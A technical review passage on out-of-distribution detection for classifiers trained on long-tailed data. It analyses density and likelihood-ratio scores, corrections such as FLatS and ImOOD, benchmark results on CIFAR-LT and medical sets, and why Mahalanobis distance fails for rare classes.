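Each density is the better score for a test set with the same class mix. This agrees with *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025), which proves that if novel inputs are spread evenly, ranking inputs by the density of the test set's ID inputs gives the highest possible AUROC. The standard long-tailed benchmarks train on an imbalanced mix and test on a balanced one, so even a perfect estimate of the training density would be the wrong score for them.

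Choosing the weights therefore means deciding which errors matter most. An operator who wants the fewest wrong decisions overall should use the class frequencies expected in deployment. One who wants rare and common snakes to have the same chance of recognition should use equal weights, but will then miss more novelties or falsely reject more common snakes.

Some scores already leave out the class frequencies. Lin and Gu show that, if each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class depends only on the input's highest density under any single class. In the example, this distance accepts the same inputs as the density with equal class weights. It still needs an accurate mean for the tail class, which is assumed in the example.

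### Density changes with the coordinates

Density also depends partly on how the network lays out its embeddings. Suppose another network compresses the line around 6 by a factor of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged. The tail class now occupies a hundredth of the space, so its peak density rises from 0.004 to 0.4. The detector would accept its members, even though neither the images nor their frequencies have changed.

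*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports a more general version of this point from Le Lan and Dinh, who argued that a density score is unreliable even with a perfect model of the ID data, because its results depend on the representation. Järve and colleagues agree that density rankings change with the coordinates, but they see this as a reason to look for a representation in which novel inputs are spread evenly. They fitted a diffusion model, a strong density estimator, to the embeddings of ordinary image classifiers. Its density score had an AUROC of 87% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, and 73% with the two datasets swapped. They describe their results as competitive with the best detectors, but even on these balanced training sets the separation was far from complete.

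In high dimensions, density is also a poor guide to where samples lie. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the example of a bell curve in many dimensions, where density is highest at the centre but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around it. With 512 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the shell is about 22.6 units from the centre. A novel input at the centre would have a higher density than any real member of the class, so density alone would not flag it as new.

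Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, or points that are unusual for the training data. But they treat novelty detection as the different problem of deciding which of two possible sources an input came from. A rare snake is an outlier among common snakes, but it comes from the known source.

### Comparing ID density with novel density

If both densities were known, the best score would be their ratio:

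p_out(z) / p_in(z)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test that falsely rejects the same share of ID inputs misses fewer novel ones than a threshold on the ratio of the novel density to the ID density. This ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Changing the coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, because squeezing a region multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Suppose that the novel inputs in the two-class example follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 3, halfway between the classes.

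| Position | ID density | Novel density | Novel ÷ ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, centre of the head class | 0.395 | 0.0044 | 0.01 |
| 3, centre of the novel inputs | 0.0044 | 0.399 | 90 |
| 6, centre of the tail class | 0.0040 | 0.0044 | 1.1 |

Density alone ranks the most typical novel input as slightly more familiar than the most typical tail member. The ratio correctly ranks the tail member as more familiar, by a wide margin.

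But the ratio still depends on the class weights. If the tail class made up 0.01% of ID inputs instead of 1%, the ratio at its centre would be 111, higher than the 90 at the centre of the novel inputs. A detector with perfect knowledge would then reject typical tail members before typical novel inputs, and this would minimise total errors. Knowing the novel density makes a rare class easier to protect, but an operator who wants to protect a class that rare still has to give it more weight than its frequency implies.

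Nobody knows the density of novel inputs, so detectors need a stand-in for it. Zhang and Wischik show that many existing scores amount to likelihood ratios with different stand-ins. If the stand-in is a constant, the result is the ordinary density threshold. Other scores use the density of a broad collection of images, or use file compression on the assumption that images which compress well are more common among novel inputs.

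### FLatS: a second neighbour distance

FLatS, the method that Lin and Gu built for requests to a digital assistant, uses English Wikipedia as its stand-in. Its novelty score is

(k-th neighbour distance to the training requests) − α · (k-th neighbour distance to Wikipedia text)

with k = 10 and α = 0.5. A request looks novel if it is far from the training data, and more so if it is close to general text.

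The second term could help with rare types of request. Suppose that a request of a known but rare type lies 0.9 from its training neighbour and 1.2 from Wikipedia, while a novel request lies 0.8 from its training neighbour and 0.7 from Wikipedia. The first distance alone ranks the rare request as more novel. FLatS scores the rare request 0.30 and the novel one 0.45, which ranks them correctly. If both were equally far from Wikipedia, the second term would not change their order.

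On four datasets of such requests, FLatS had an average FPR95 of 14.9%, compared with 17.4% for neighbour distance. The improvement was 3.8 points on one dataset with five known request types, but only 2.0 points on a set of banking requests, where FLatS still had an FPR95 of 40.0%. Adding the Wikipedia term also improved every other score Lin and Gu tried it with on their main dataset. That dataset averages 100 training requests for each of its 150 types, and Lin and Gu report no results by class size, so the benefit for rare classes is untested.

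The score is also only loosely a likelihood ratio. Under the density formula for neighbour distance, the logarithm of the ratio is proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the two distances, but FLatS subtracts the distances themselves. It sets α by trying five values. The theory supports taking the density of novel examples into account, but it doesn't justify the formula FLatS uses.

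### From training frequencies to equal frequencies

Liu and colleagues, who counted errors and found false rejections concentrated in the tail classes, address the class weights directly. Their framework, ImOOD, derives in four steps how the probability that an image is ID would change if all K classes were equally common.

1. The probability that image x belongs to class y is the probability that it is ID, times the probability of class y given that it is ID: P(y | x) = P(y | x, ID) · P(ID | x).
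2. Bayes' rule gives P(y | x) = P(x | y) · π_y / P(x), where π_y is the frequency of class y in the training set. If all classes were equally common, 1/K would replace π_y.
3. Dividing the second version by the first gives P_bal(y | x) = γ_y(x) · P(y | x) / π_y. The subscript "bal" marks the balanced case, and γ_y(x) = P_bal(x | y) / (K · P(x | y)).
4. Adding up over the classes gives P_bal(ID | x) = β(x) · P(ID | x), where

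β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) · P(y | x, ID) / π_y

If images within each class have the same distribution in both cases, γ is 1/K. Then β is the average, over the K classes, of each class's probability divided by its frequency. For a balanced training set, β equals 1 and has no effect.

In CIFAR-10-LT, airplanes make up 40.3% of the training images, automobiles 24.2% and trucks 0.40%. Suppose that the classifier gives a real truck a 60% chance of being a truck and a 40% chance of being an airplane. Then

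β = (0.6/0.0040 + 0.4/0.403) / 10 ≈ 15

A novel image to which the classifier assigns a 90% probability of being an airplane and 10% of being an automobile has a β of only 0.26. If the detector had given the truck a 30% probability of being ID and the novel image 60%, the correction would reverse their order. The correction is intended to raise the scores of tail inputs and lower those of novel inputs that the classifier misclassifies as head classes.

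But multiplying 30% by 15 gives 450%, which can't be a probability. The error comes from the third step, where Liu and colleagues assume that P(x), the overall probability of seeing image x, is the same in both cases. It can't be, since making trucks more common makes pictures of trucks more common. Balancing the classes multiplies the density of ID images at x by β and leaves the density of novel images alone. So β should multiply the *odds* that the image is ID:

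P_bal(ID | x) / P_bal(novel | x) = β(x) · P(ID | x) / P(novel | x)

With γ = 1/K, this version is exact if the overall share of novel inputs stays the same. The truck's odds rise from 0.43 to about 6.4, a probability of 87%, while the novel image's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.40, a probability of 28%.

The two versions can rank inputs differently. For example, one input might have a 90% probability of being ID and β = 1, and another a 50% probability and β = 2. Multiplying the probabilities by β gives 0.9 and 1.0, so the second input looks more familiar. Multiplying the odds by β gives 9 and 2, so the first looks more familiar.

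### Is γ constant?

Assuming γ is constant is reasonable for the images themselves, because discarding trucks at random doesn't change what trucks look like. But a network trained on only 50 trucks may still learn a distorted representation of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the network overestimates the density of images like those 50. They therefore add a layer that learns γ and include the correction in the training loss. They compare several versions on CIFAR-10-LT, starting from a detector with one extra output that separates ID from novel images.

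| Treatment of γ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06% | 33.39% |
| Constant, in training | 89.75% | 32.67% |
| Learned for each class | 92.04% | 31.24% |
| Learned for each class and image | 92.23% | 29.95% |
| Constant, applied after training | 90.34% | 32.10% |
| Fitted curve from another network, applied after training | 90.86% | 30.80% |

With a constant γ, the correction barely changes the AUROC, so nearly all the gain comes from learning γ. This weakens the theorem as an explanation of the gain. If γ can take any positive value, β can too, and some β will always turn one detector's probability into another's. The experiment supports a learned correction that depends on the class, but it doesn't confirm that the bias has the size given by the formula.

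The learned γ was larger for images from head classes than for those from tail classes, so it partly cancelled the division by class frequency. This may be because Liu and colleagues train the classifier with logit adjustment, which already corrects its raw logits for class frequency. If the formula uses the softmax of those logits, dividing by the frequencies corrects for imbalance a second time.

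The formula also helps with novel inputs only if the classifier assigns them to head classes. Outlier exposure instead encourages the classifier to spread probability evenly across classes. If each class of CIFAR-10-LT gets 10%, β is about 6.2, with nearly two thirds of that coming from the two smallest classes, and the correction would make the input look more familiar. This case seems to be common. Liu and colleagues found that, among the novel images that a network with outlier exposure detected correctly, its average confidence in the predicted class was only 11% to 16%. The probability that these images are ID may be so low that raising it does no harm, but a borderline novel image could be missed.

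### Comparing the prediction with the class frequencies

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, correct finished detectors in a different way. By maximum softmax probability, an input is most novel when the network gives every class the same probability. Jiang and colleagues argue that after imbalanced training, the probabilities a network gives a novel input should match the class frequencies in the training data. If 40% of the training images are airplanes, an image that carries no information about the known classes should get a 40% probability of being an airplane.

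They apply this idea in two ways. For scores that compare the output with an even spread, they put the class frequencies in its place. The maximum softmax probability, where larger means more familiar, becomes

max over classes of (p_y − π_y)

An airplane prediction with 90% confidence now scores 0.50 on CIFAR-10-LT, and a truck prediction with 60% confidence scores 0.60. For other scores, such as energy, they multiply the familiarity score by

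1 − cos(p, π)

Here the cosine measures how similar the predicted probabilities are to the class frequencies. An output that resembles the frequencies gets a weight near zero, so it looks novel.

The argument assumes that novel images are statistically independent of the known classes, so conditioning on a novel image leaves the class frequencies unchanged. But the network learned its probabilities from ID images and need not return those frequencies for other images. It will probably label an unknown snake that resembles one known species as that species.

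The two-class example shows both outcomes. At 3, halfway between the classes, an ideal classifier gives the head class a probability of 99%, which matches its class frequency. At 12, beyond the tail class, it gives the tail class a probability of almost 100%. A novel input at 12 would get a corrected score of 0.99, making it look as familiar as the centre of the tail class, while the centre of the head class would score only 0.01.

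Jiang and colleagues tested the corrections on a heavily imbalanced selection of ImageNet images, with novel images from four other collections. The average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose only from 60.0% to 60.7%. With 1,000 classes, most class frequencies are tiny, so subtracting them changes the score little. Reweighting raised the energy score from 59.9% to 73.0% and ODIN, a softmax score with a high temperature, from 60.7% to 77.7%. But the cosine term alone also reached 77.7%, so ODIN seems to have added almost nothing.

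The cosine term was also unstable. When Jiang and colleagues redrew the training set ten times, with different classes in the tail, its average AUROC was only about 65%. Their correction to GradNorm did better, raising the average AUROC over the same draws from about 72% to 75%. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its output equal for every class. The correction replaces that equal output with the class frequencies.

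For one training set, they also report GradNorm's FPR95 separately for head classes (more than 100 training images) and tail classes (fewer than 20).

| Novel images | Head, before | Head, after | Tail, before | Tail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 66.5% | 51.9% | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| SUN (scenes) | 73.2% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 70.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 82.7% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 81.0% |
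| Textures | 83.6% | 83.4% | 86.6% | 77.0% |

The tail classes improved on all four collections, but the head classes got worse on both sets of scenes. This is the same trade-off as in the two-class example, although the correction helped both groups on the nature photographs. Gains were smaller when the novel images resembled the training classes. With an imbalanced CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as novel data, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 83.6% to 85.4%. Subtracting the frequencies from the softmax probabilities lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 81.8% to 74.8%, although its FPR95 improved.

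### Dividing by a tiny frequency

Subtracting a class's frequency from its predicted probability changes that probability by at most the frequency, but dividing by the frequency can change it far more. The smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has 5 of about 10,850 images, a frequency of 0.046%, and the largest has a frequency of 4.6%. Dividing by these frequencies gives about 22 for both a 1% probability of the smallest class and a 100% probability of the largest. Any input with a stray 1% probability of the smallest class therefore looks as familiar as one assigned to the largest class with 100% probability.

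The sum in β has the same weakness. If the classifier is certain of the largest class, β is about 0.22. Moving one percentage point of probability from that class to the smallest one doubles β. The correction would be reliable only if the classifier could estimate the probability of the rarest class to within a few hundredths of a percentage point after training on five examples of it.

The frequency can also be unreliable. If the training images are a random sample of the images the detector will receive, a count as small as five typically varies by about two from one sample to the next.

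Jiang and colleagues tried division as well, scoring each input by its largest ratio of class probability to class frequency. On their imbalanced ImageNet set, the average AUROC was 61.6%, slightly higher than the plain softmax score's average of about 60%. But the change varied widely between test sets. The AUROC rose from about 64% to 82% on the nature photographs and fell from about 67% to 58% and 55% on the two sets of scenes, not far above chance.

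## How much does detection worsen under imbalance, and on which classes do the errors fall?

The density arguments imply that a detector trained on long-tailed data will reject many members of the rare classes. The number depends on how the network arranges its embeddings, so we can't predict it from these arguments. Wang and colleagues measured how much detection worsens overall by training the same detectors on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-LT.

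### Six detectors on balanced and long-tailed data

Every run used a ResNet-18, a small standard image network. One detector was the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The other five also learned from auxiliary outliers:

- outlier exposure
- EnergyOE, the version of outlier exposure for the energy score
- OECC, which changes the loss on outliers and adds a term to calibrate the network's confidence
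- NTOM, which puts all outliers in one extra class and trains on the most informative ones
- SOFL, which combines outliers with self-supervised learning

Both cases used the same balanced set of ID test images, and the results are averages over six novel test sets. FPR95 here is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags as novel when it detects 95% of the novel images.

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10-LT | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10-LT | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-LT |
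|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.86% | 72.28% | 52.52% | 66.07% | 93.45% | 72.34% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68% | 89.92% | 14.59% | 34.80% | 92.81% | 73.30% |
| EnergyOE | 96.59% | 89.31% | 14.80% | 40.88% | 93.07% | 74.68% |
| SOFL | 96.74% | 91.13% | 14.57% | 34.98% | 89.13% | 54.42% |
| OECC | 96.27% | 87.28% | 14.77% | 45.24% | 91.95% | 60.16% |
| NTOM | 96.92% | 92.89% | 14.95% | 29.03% | 91.44% | 66.41% |

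All six detectors got worse on every measure. For outlier exposure, false rejections more than doubled, although AUROC fell only from 96.7% to 89.9%. Out of 10,000 known test images, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 rejects about 1,460 and the one trained on CIFAR-10-LT rejects about 3,480.

These averages don't show which classes the extra 2,020 rejected images came from. If all of them came from the five smallest classes, which supply half the test images, the rejection rate would be about 55% in those classes and would stay at 15% in the five largest.

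Results on balanced data also didn't show which method would tolerate imbalance best. The five detectors trained with outliers differed by at most 0.4 points in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but by up to 16 points on CIFAR-10-LT. Good detection didn't guarantee good classification either, as SOFL had the second-highest AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT but classified only 54% of the known images correctly.

The error rate also depends on the novel images. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints results for outlier exposure on each novel test set. With CIFAR-10-LT as the training set, FPR95 was 16% on images of house numbers and 57% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100-LT, it ranged from 58% to 81% across the test sets.

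The experiment shows that detection gets worse on the long-tailed set for several kinds of detector. All six detectors compute their scores from the classifier's output, so the experiment doesn't test detectors that use neighbour distance.

### Imbalance or lost data?

CIFAR-10-LT also has only about 12,400 training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, so some of the decline could come from the smaller training set rather than the imbalance. Training on a balanced set of the same total size, with about 1,240 images per class, would separate the two effects. None of the studies in this section includes this control, so the fall from 96.7% to 89.9% is their combined effect.

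If the errors fall mainly on the tail classes, that would suggest that class size matters and not only the total number of images. For example, when the airplane class keeps all 5,000 of its images and the truck class keeps only 50, errors could be more common on trucks because 50 images are too few to learn from, or because the network trains on 100 times as many airplanes. Training on 50 images of every class would help distinguish these explanations. They call for different remedies, since reweighting the classes can offset the surplus of airplanes but can't supply missing views of trucks.

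Comparisons between papers can't replace these controls, because results for the same method vary too much. For EnergyOE on ImageNet-LT, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 75.6%, while *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.3%. Both papers claim better results than earlier methods, but the first paper's figure for EnergyOE, an older method, is higher than the 74.8% that the second reports for its own method.

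### Adding methods for imbalanced classification

To counter the imbalance, Wang and colleagues tried combining outlier exposure with three methods that already help classifiers with rare classes: re-weighting the loss in favour of those classes, logit adjustment and classifier normalisation. The last, also called τ-norm, divides each class's weight vector in the output layer by a power of the vector's length, which tends to be greater for common classes.

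| Training set | Added to outlier exposure | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Nothing | 89.92% | 34.80% | 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Re-weighting | 89.34% | 37.09% | 70.35% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Classifier normalisation | 89.58% | 33.80% | 73.33% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Logit adjustment | 89.46% | 34.94% | 73.93% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Nothing | 72.62% | 68.69% | 39.33% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Re-weighting | 72.07% | 70.62% | 39.42% |
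| CIFAR-100-LT | Classifier normalisation | 72.71% | 68.04% | 40.87% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Logit adjustment | 72.56% | 68.24% | 42.06% |

None of the three methods reliably improved detection. Most of the differences in AUROC are too small to interpret, since repeated runs of outlier exposure have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 0.7 on CIFAR-100-LT. The largest change in FPR95 was a 2.3-point increase from re-weighting on CIFAR-10-LT. Logit adjustment raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT by nearly three points but left detection almost unchanged.

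Peng and colleagues repeated part of the test on CIFAR-100-LT with two other scores and got a more mixed result. They used the energy score and a version of ODIN that slightly alters each image to strengthen the network's prediction and then computes the energy. Re-weighting lowered the energy score's AUROC from 71.5% to 67.8% but raised ODIN's from 71.5% to 73.8%. Classifier normalisation raised both, to 72.2% for the energy score and 75.2% for ODIN. Peng and colleagues give no run-to-run variation for this comparison, so the energy score's 0.7-point gain may be noise. But ODIN's 3.7-point gain suggests that Wang and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to every score.

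However, classifier normalisation can't improve neighbour-distance scores, because it changes only the output layer of a trained network and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Logit adjustment after training can't improve them either, for the same reason. Re-weighting, or logit adjustment in the loss, could improve them only if the new loss led the network to learn better embeddings.

### Which classes are rejected, and which labels do missed novelties get?

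Liu and colleagues counted the errors of three detectors on CIFAR-10-LT: outlier exposure, an energy-based detector, and PASCL, a training method by Wang and colleagues that pushes the embeddings of tail classes away from those of outliers. They recorded the true class of each known image that a detector rejected and the predicted class of each novel image that it accepted. Most of the wrongly rejected images belonged to tail classes, and the network assigned most of the missed novel images to head classes.

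All three detectors falsely rejected more images from tail classes. The test set has 1,000 images of every class, so the rate of false rejection was also higher for these classes. Training with PASCL didn't remove this difference, even though Wang and colleagues designed it to protect tail classes.

The count of missed novelties is harder to interpret because a novel image belongs to none of the known classes. A network biased toward airplanes may label most novel images as airplanes, whether or not the detector catches them. Checking whether the detector misses novel images labelled as airplanes more often than others would also require the predicted labels of the novel images it caught. Liu and colleagues explain both errors by the network assigning large areas of embedding space to head classes and small areas to tail classes. Under this explanation, a novel image is more likely to fall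 inside a head class's area, and a real truck is more likely to fall outside the area for trucks.

Using a network pre-trained on other images, Udayangani and colleagues plotted the misclassified ID images in CIFAR-100-LT by class and found that errors increased toward the rare classes. They also report that "OOD misses" were much higher for rare classes. Since the plot counts errors on ID images, the phrase probably means ID images mistaken for novel ones, which would agree with Liu and colleagues. If it instead means novel images accepted as members of rare classes, the two studies disagree about which classes novel images are mistaken for.

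### What imbalance does to the embeddings

The embeddings also appear to change under imbalance. Wang and colleagues plotted, in two dimensions, the embeddings from a network trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, using 100 test images per class and 100 novel images. The airplanes, automobiles and birds, the three largest classes, stayed mostly apart from the novel images. The horses and ships, with about 139 and 83 training images, overlapped heavily with them. In the same kind of plot for ordinary CIFAR-10, the novel images were well separated from all ten classes.

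Feng and colleagues found a less clear division. They used a network trained with an extra class for outliers to plot 300 head images, 300 tail images and 300 images of house numbers. The house numbers mixed with some of the tail images and a few of the head images.

These pictures should be interpreted with some caution, because reducing 512 dimensions to two discards most of the information about distance. One from Udayangani and colleagues shows a pre-trained network separating tail classes from novel images better than a network trained from scratch with outlier exposure. But in their measurements, pre-training alone raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT only from 89.8% to 91.4%, and it worsened the FPR95 from 34.7% to 36.4%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the AUROC fell slightly.

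The training process offers one explanation for the overlap. At each step, the usual classification loss changes the truck class's weight vector in proportion to

Σ_i (t_i − p_i) · z_i

Here z_i is the embedding of training image i, p_i is the probability the network gives that the image shows a truck, and t_i is 1 if it shows a truck and 0 otherwise. Each truck image therefore moves the weight vector toward its own embedding, and every other image moves the vector away from its own embedding.

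Early in training, when the network gives every class a probability of about 10%, each truck image raises the truck logit with a strength of 0.9, and each other image lowers it with a strength of 0.1. In balanced CIFAR-10, the two effects cancel, because the 5,000 trucks and the 45,000 other images each have a total strength of 4,500. In CIFAR-10-LT, the 50 trucks raise the truck logit with a total strength of 45, while the 12,358 other images lower it with 1,236. The 5,000 airplanes raise the airplane logit with a total strength of 4,500, while the other images lower it with only 741.

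About 99% of the images that push against the truck vector also push against the ship vector, so the two vectors move in nearly the same direction, away from the head classes. In the extreme case, called minority collapse, the weight vectors of the smallest classes point the same way, and the output layer can no longer tell those classes apart. Since training draws embeddings toward the weight vector of their class, the truck and ship embeddings would crowd together too. The calculation describes only the start of training, because the pushes weaken as the network learns to give the other images a low probability of being trucks. It gives a possible reason for crowding but doesn't measure how much occurs in the networks that Wang and colleagues trained.

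Crowding in feature space doesn't necessarily harm a nearest-neighbour novelty score. A truck image surrounded by ship images still has close neighbours, so it looks familiar even if the classifier labels it a ship. Detection worsens if novel images land in the same region. This is plausible, because much of what the network learns about trucks and ships is that they are not airplanes or automobiles, which is equally true of a novel object.

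In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) argue instead that tail-class embeddings are sparse, unevenly spread and biased toward the head classes, which makes distances unreliable. They give this as a reason for their method but don't measure it separately. Both this problem and crowding could occur, since a class's few training images could lie close together while its test images scatter.

Udayangani and colleagues provide more direct evidence about neighbours. They built a graph of ID images and outliers, linking each image to its nearest neighbours by the angle between embeddings. For each CIFAR-100-LT class, they then calculated the average number of neighbours of each type. Most neighbours of tail images were also from tail classes, although the 50 tail classes supply less than a tenth of the ID training images. This suggests that a tail image's neighbours need not come mainly from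 head classes, though they could still belong to a different tail class. They also report that most OOD images lay in neighbourhoods of tail images, where a distance score would have trouble separating the two.

Some of the damage from imbalance is in the output layer rather than the embeddings. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, classifier normalisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 38.6% to 47.4%. The standard form of this method doesn't change the embeddings, so the network must already have learned distinctions that its biased output layer failed to use. With outlier exposure, Wang and colleagues gained only 1.5 points from the same method, so the size of the effect depends on the training.

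### Nearest-neighbour results on long-tailed data

Two recent papers report results for neighbour distance itself. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on each long-tailed set, using auxiliary outliers, and compared three scores. They used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on downsized ImageNet images for the two CIFAR sets, and a larger ResNet-50 pre-trained on images without labels for ImageNet-LT. Each result is an average over six runs.

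Anudeep and Sundaresan tested the scores on three medical collections: retinal photographs, skin lesion photographs and microscope images of colorectal tissue. They gave each training set an imbalance ratio of 50 and used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The retina set is especially small, with 846 training images in 16 classes. At that ratio, its smallest class can have at most 13 images.

The table gives the AUROC of each score.

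| Training set | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 90.20% | 92.89% | 94.10% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 72.57% | 74.91% | 79.04% |
| ImageNet-LT | 70.65% | 68.91% | 72.27% |
| Retina | 69.82% | 71.50% | 90.87% |
| Skin lesions | 69.90% | 68.20% | 85.16% |
| Colorectal tissue | 72.27% | 73.08% | 91.68% |

Neighbour distance was worse than the softmax-based score on all six training sets, and worse than the Mahalanobis distance on four. The Mahalanobis distance also did better in some later tests on balanced data, so its lead here isn't evidence of an effect of imbalance.

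The comparison behind the gaps of 15 to 21 points on the medical sets is uneven. The softmax-based score there is MARVEL's own and uses outputs that Anudeep and Sundaresan trained directly on outlier images, while the distance scores use only the embeddings. The medical averages also cover five kinds of test input, including everyday photographs and artificially damaged images of known classes. On the hardest kind, disease or tissue classes withheld from training, even MARVEL's full detector had an AUROC of 60% for the retina, 54% for skin lesions and 69% for colorectal tissue. Anudeep and Sundaresan don't give a separate neighbour-distance result for these withheld classes, where a rare known class and a new one are most likely to look alike.

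On CIFAR-10-LT, neighbour distance had an AUROC only four points below that of the softmax score, but its FPR95 was 55.5%, compared with 23.2% for softmax. This gap suggests that a minority of images with extreme scores causes much of the increase in FPR95. Which images they are depends on how Udayangani and colleagues calculated FPR95. They define it at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so a group of rare-class images far from the training data could raise the threshold and let in many novel images. But their value for PASCL, 33.36%, exactly matches the one Wang and colleagues obtained under the opposite convention, which sets the threshold to detect 95% of novel images. If the neighbour result also follows that convention, the novel images closest to the training data determine the threshold, and rare classes need not be responsible.

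The pattern also didn't hold on ImageNet-LT, where neighbour distance had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods compared, including Udayangani and colleagues' own. Its FPR95 was 78.1%, against 85.1% for the softmax score.

Neither paper, nor any other study in this section, splits neighbour-distance results by class size. That split would be the most direct evidence on whether neighbour-distance detectors wrongly flag images from rare known classes as novel. The two papers also don't state the value of k alongside their results, so it is unclear how many tail classes had fewer than k images. Neither paper trains the same detector on a balanced set, so the results don't show how much imbalance worsened detection.

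The averages give a rough lower limit on AUROC for the rare classes in CIFAR-10-LT. Because every class has the same number of test images, the overall AUROC is the average of the per-class AUROCs. Even if neighbour distance were perfect on the five largest classes, the five smallest would need to average at least 80.4% to produce the overall 90.2%. The rare classes as a group therefore weren't close to chance, although a single class such as trucks could have been. On CIFAR-100-LT, the same calculation gives a minimum of 45% for the 50 smallest classes, so a detector could reach the overall AUROC of 72.6% while doing no better than guessing on half the classes.

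Peng and colleagues report the AUROC of their own detector and one competitor separately for classes with many, a medium number and few training images. This split is missing for neighbour distance, but calculating it would need no new training, only the scores and the class labels of the ID test images.

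## Why does distance to a class mean fail for rare classes, and can it be repaired?

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax-based score on all six long-tailed training sets in the comparison above. It describes each class by a mean and a covariance instead of by individual images, so it has no k that could exceed the size of a class. But five training images are too few to estimate either the mean or the covariance well.

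### Distance in units of spread

Let h be an input's embedding and μ_c the average embedding of class c. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the class is

M_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the novelty score is the smallest M_c(h) over all classes. The covariance matrix S records how much embeddings vary in each direction, and its inverse divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction. Suppose that a class of two-number embeddings has a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. An input 2 units to the side of the mean has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while an input 2 units above it has 4/0.25 = 16.

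The covariance can come from one class or from all of them. A class-specific covariance uses only the n_c training images of class c:

S_c = Σ_i (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ / (n_c − 1)

A pooled covariance gives every class the same shape. It sums the same products over all K classes, still measuring each image from its own class mean, and divides by N − K, where N is the total number of images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced this score for deep networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, using a pooled covariance. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the same form as a network's softmax output, which suggested to them that the embeddings might fit such a model. For a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images, the score's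 AUROC was 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 99.1%.

### Why five images fix at most four directions

Each training image contributes one displacement from the class mean. The displacements of a class add up to zero, so any four of five determine the fifth. Five images can therefore show variation in at most four independent directions. In general, the rank of the class covariance S_c, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero variance, is at most n_c − 1, where n_c is the number of training images in the class. In a 512-dimensional embedding, the estimated variance of a five-image class is therefore zero in at least 508 independent directions.

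Such a matrix has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by a variance of zero. The usual remedy is a ridge term, a small positive number λ added to the variance in every direction. For example, if a class has two training images at (0, 0) and (2, 0), its estimated vertical variance is zero. A new member at (1, 0.5) lies 0.5 above the mean. Its squared distance is 0.25/λ, so the choice of λ determines the result, which is 25 for λ = 0.01 and 2.5 for λ = 0.1.

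The same thing happens on a larger scale with real embeddings. Suppose that every class's true variance is 1 in all 512 directions. The table gives the average squared distance of a new member from its own class, for a head class whose covariance is known accurately and for a class with five images.

| Ridge λ | Head class | Five-image class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 507 | 61,000 |
| 0.1 | 465 | 6,100 |
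| 10 | 47 | 61 |

With a small ridge, members of the rare class appear very far from their own class. The detector takes the smallest distance over all classes, so their scores often come from a head class, and the rare class's own images then contribute nothing to the score. A large ridge brings the rare and head classes closer together, but it also hides most of the differences in spread that the Mahalanobis distance is meant to use.

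Medium-sized classes have the problem too. In 512 dimensions, a class needs at least 513 images for its sample covariance matrix to have full rank. The five smallest classes of CIFAR-10-LT and all 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT have fewer. Even the balanced CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so class-specific covariances would be unsuitable there too.

### What pooling gains and what it assumes

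Pooling the covariance across classes solves the rank problem. CIFAR-100-LT has about 10,850 images in 100 classes, so the pooled covariance can cover up to about 10,750 directions, far more than the 512 it needs. The estimated spread of a five-image class then comes almost entirely from the other classes.

Most of the pooled covariance comes from the head classes. In CIFAR-10-LT, airplanes contribute 40% of it and trucks contribute 0.4%. If trucks have a variance of 4 in some direction where every other class has a variance of 1, the pooled variance there is only 1.01. That direction then adds about 4 to a truck's squared distance on average, when it should add 1. Weighting all classes equally would raise the trucks' share to 10%, but the estimate would then depend more on the classes with the fewest images. Lee and colleagues use equal weighting when they add a new class to a finished detector.

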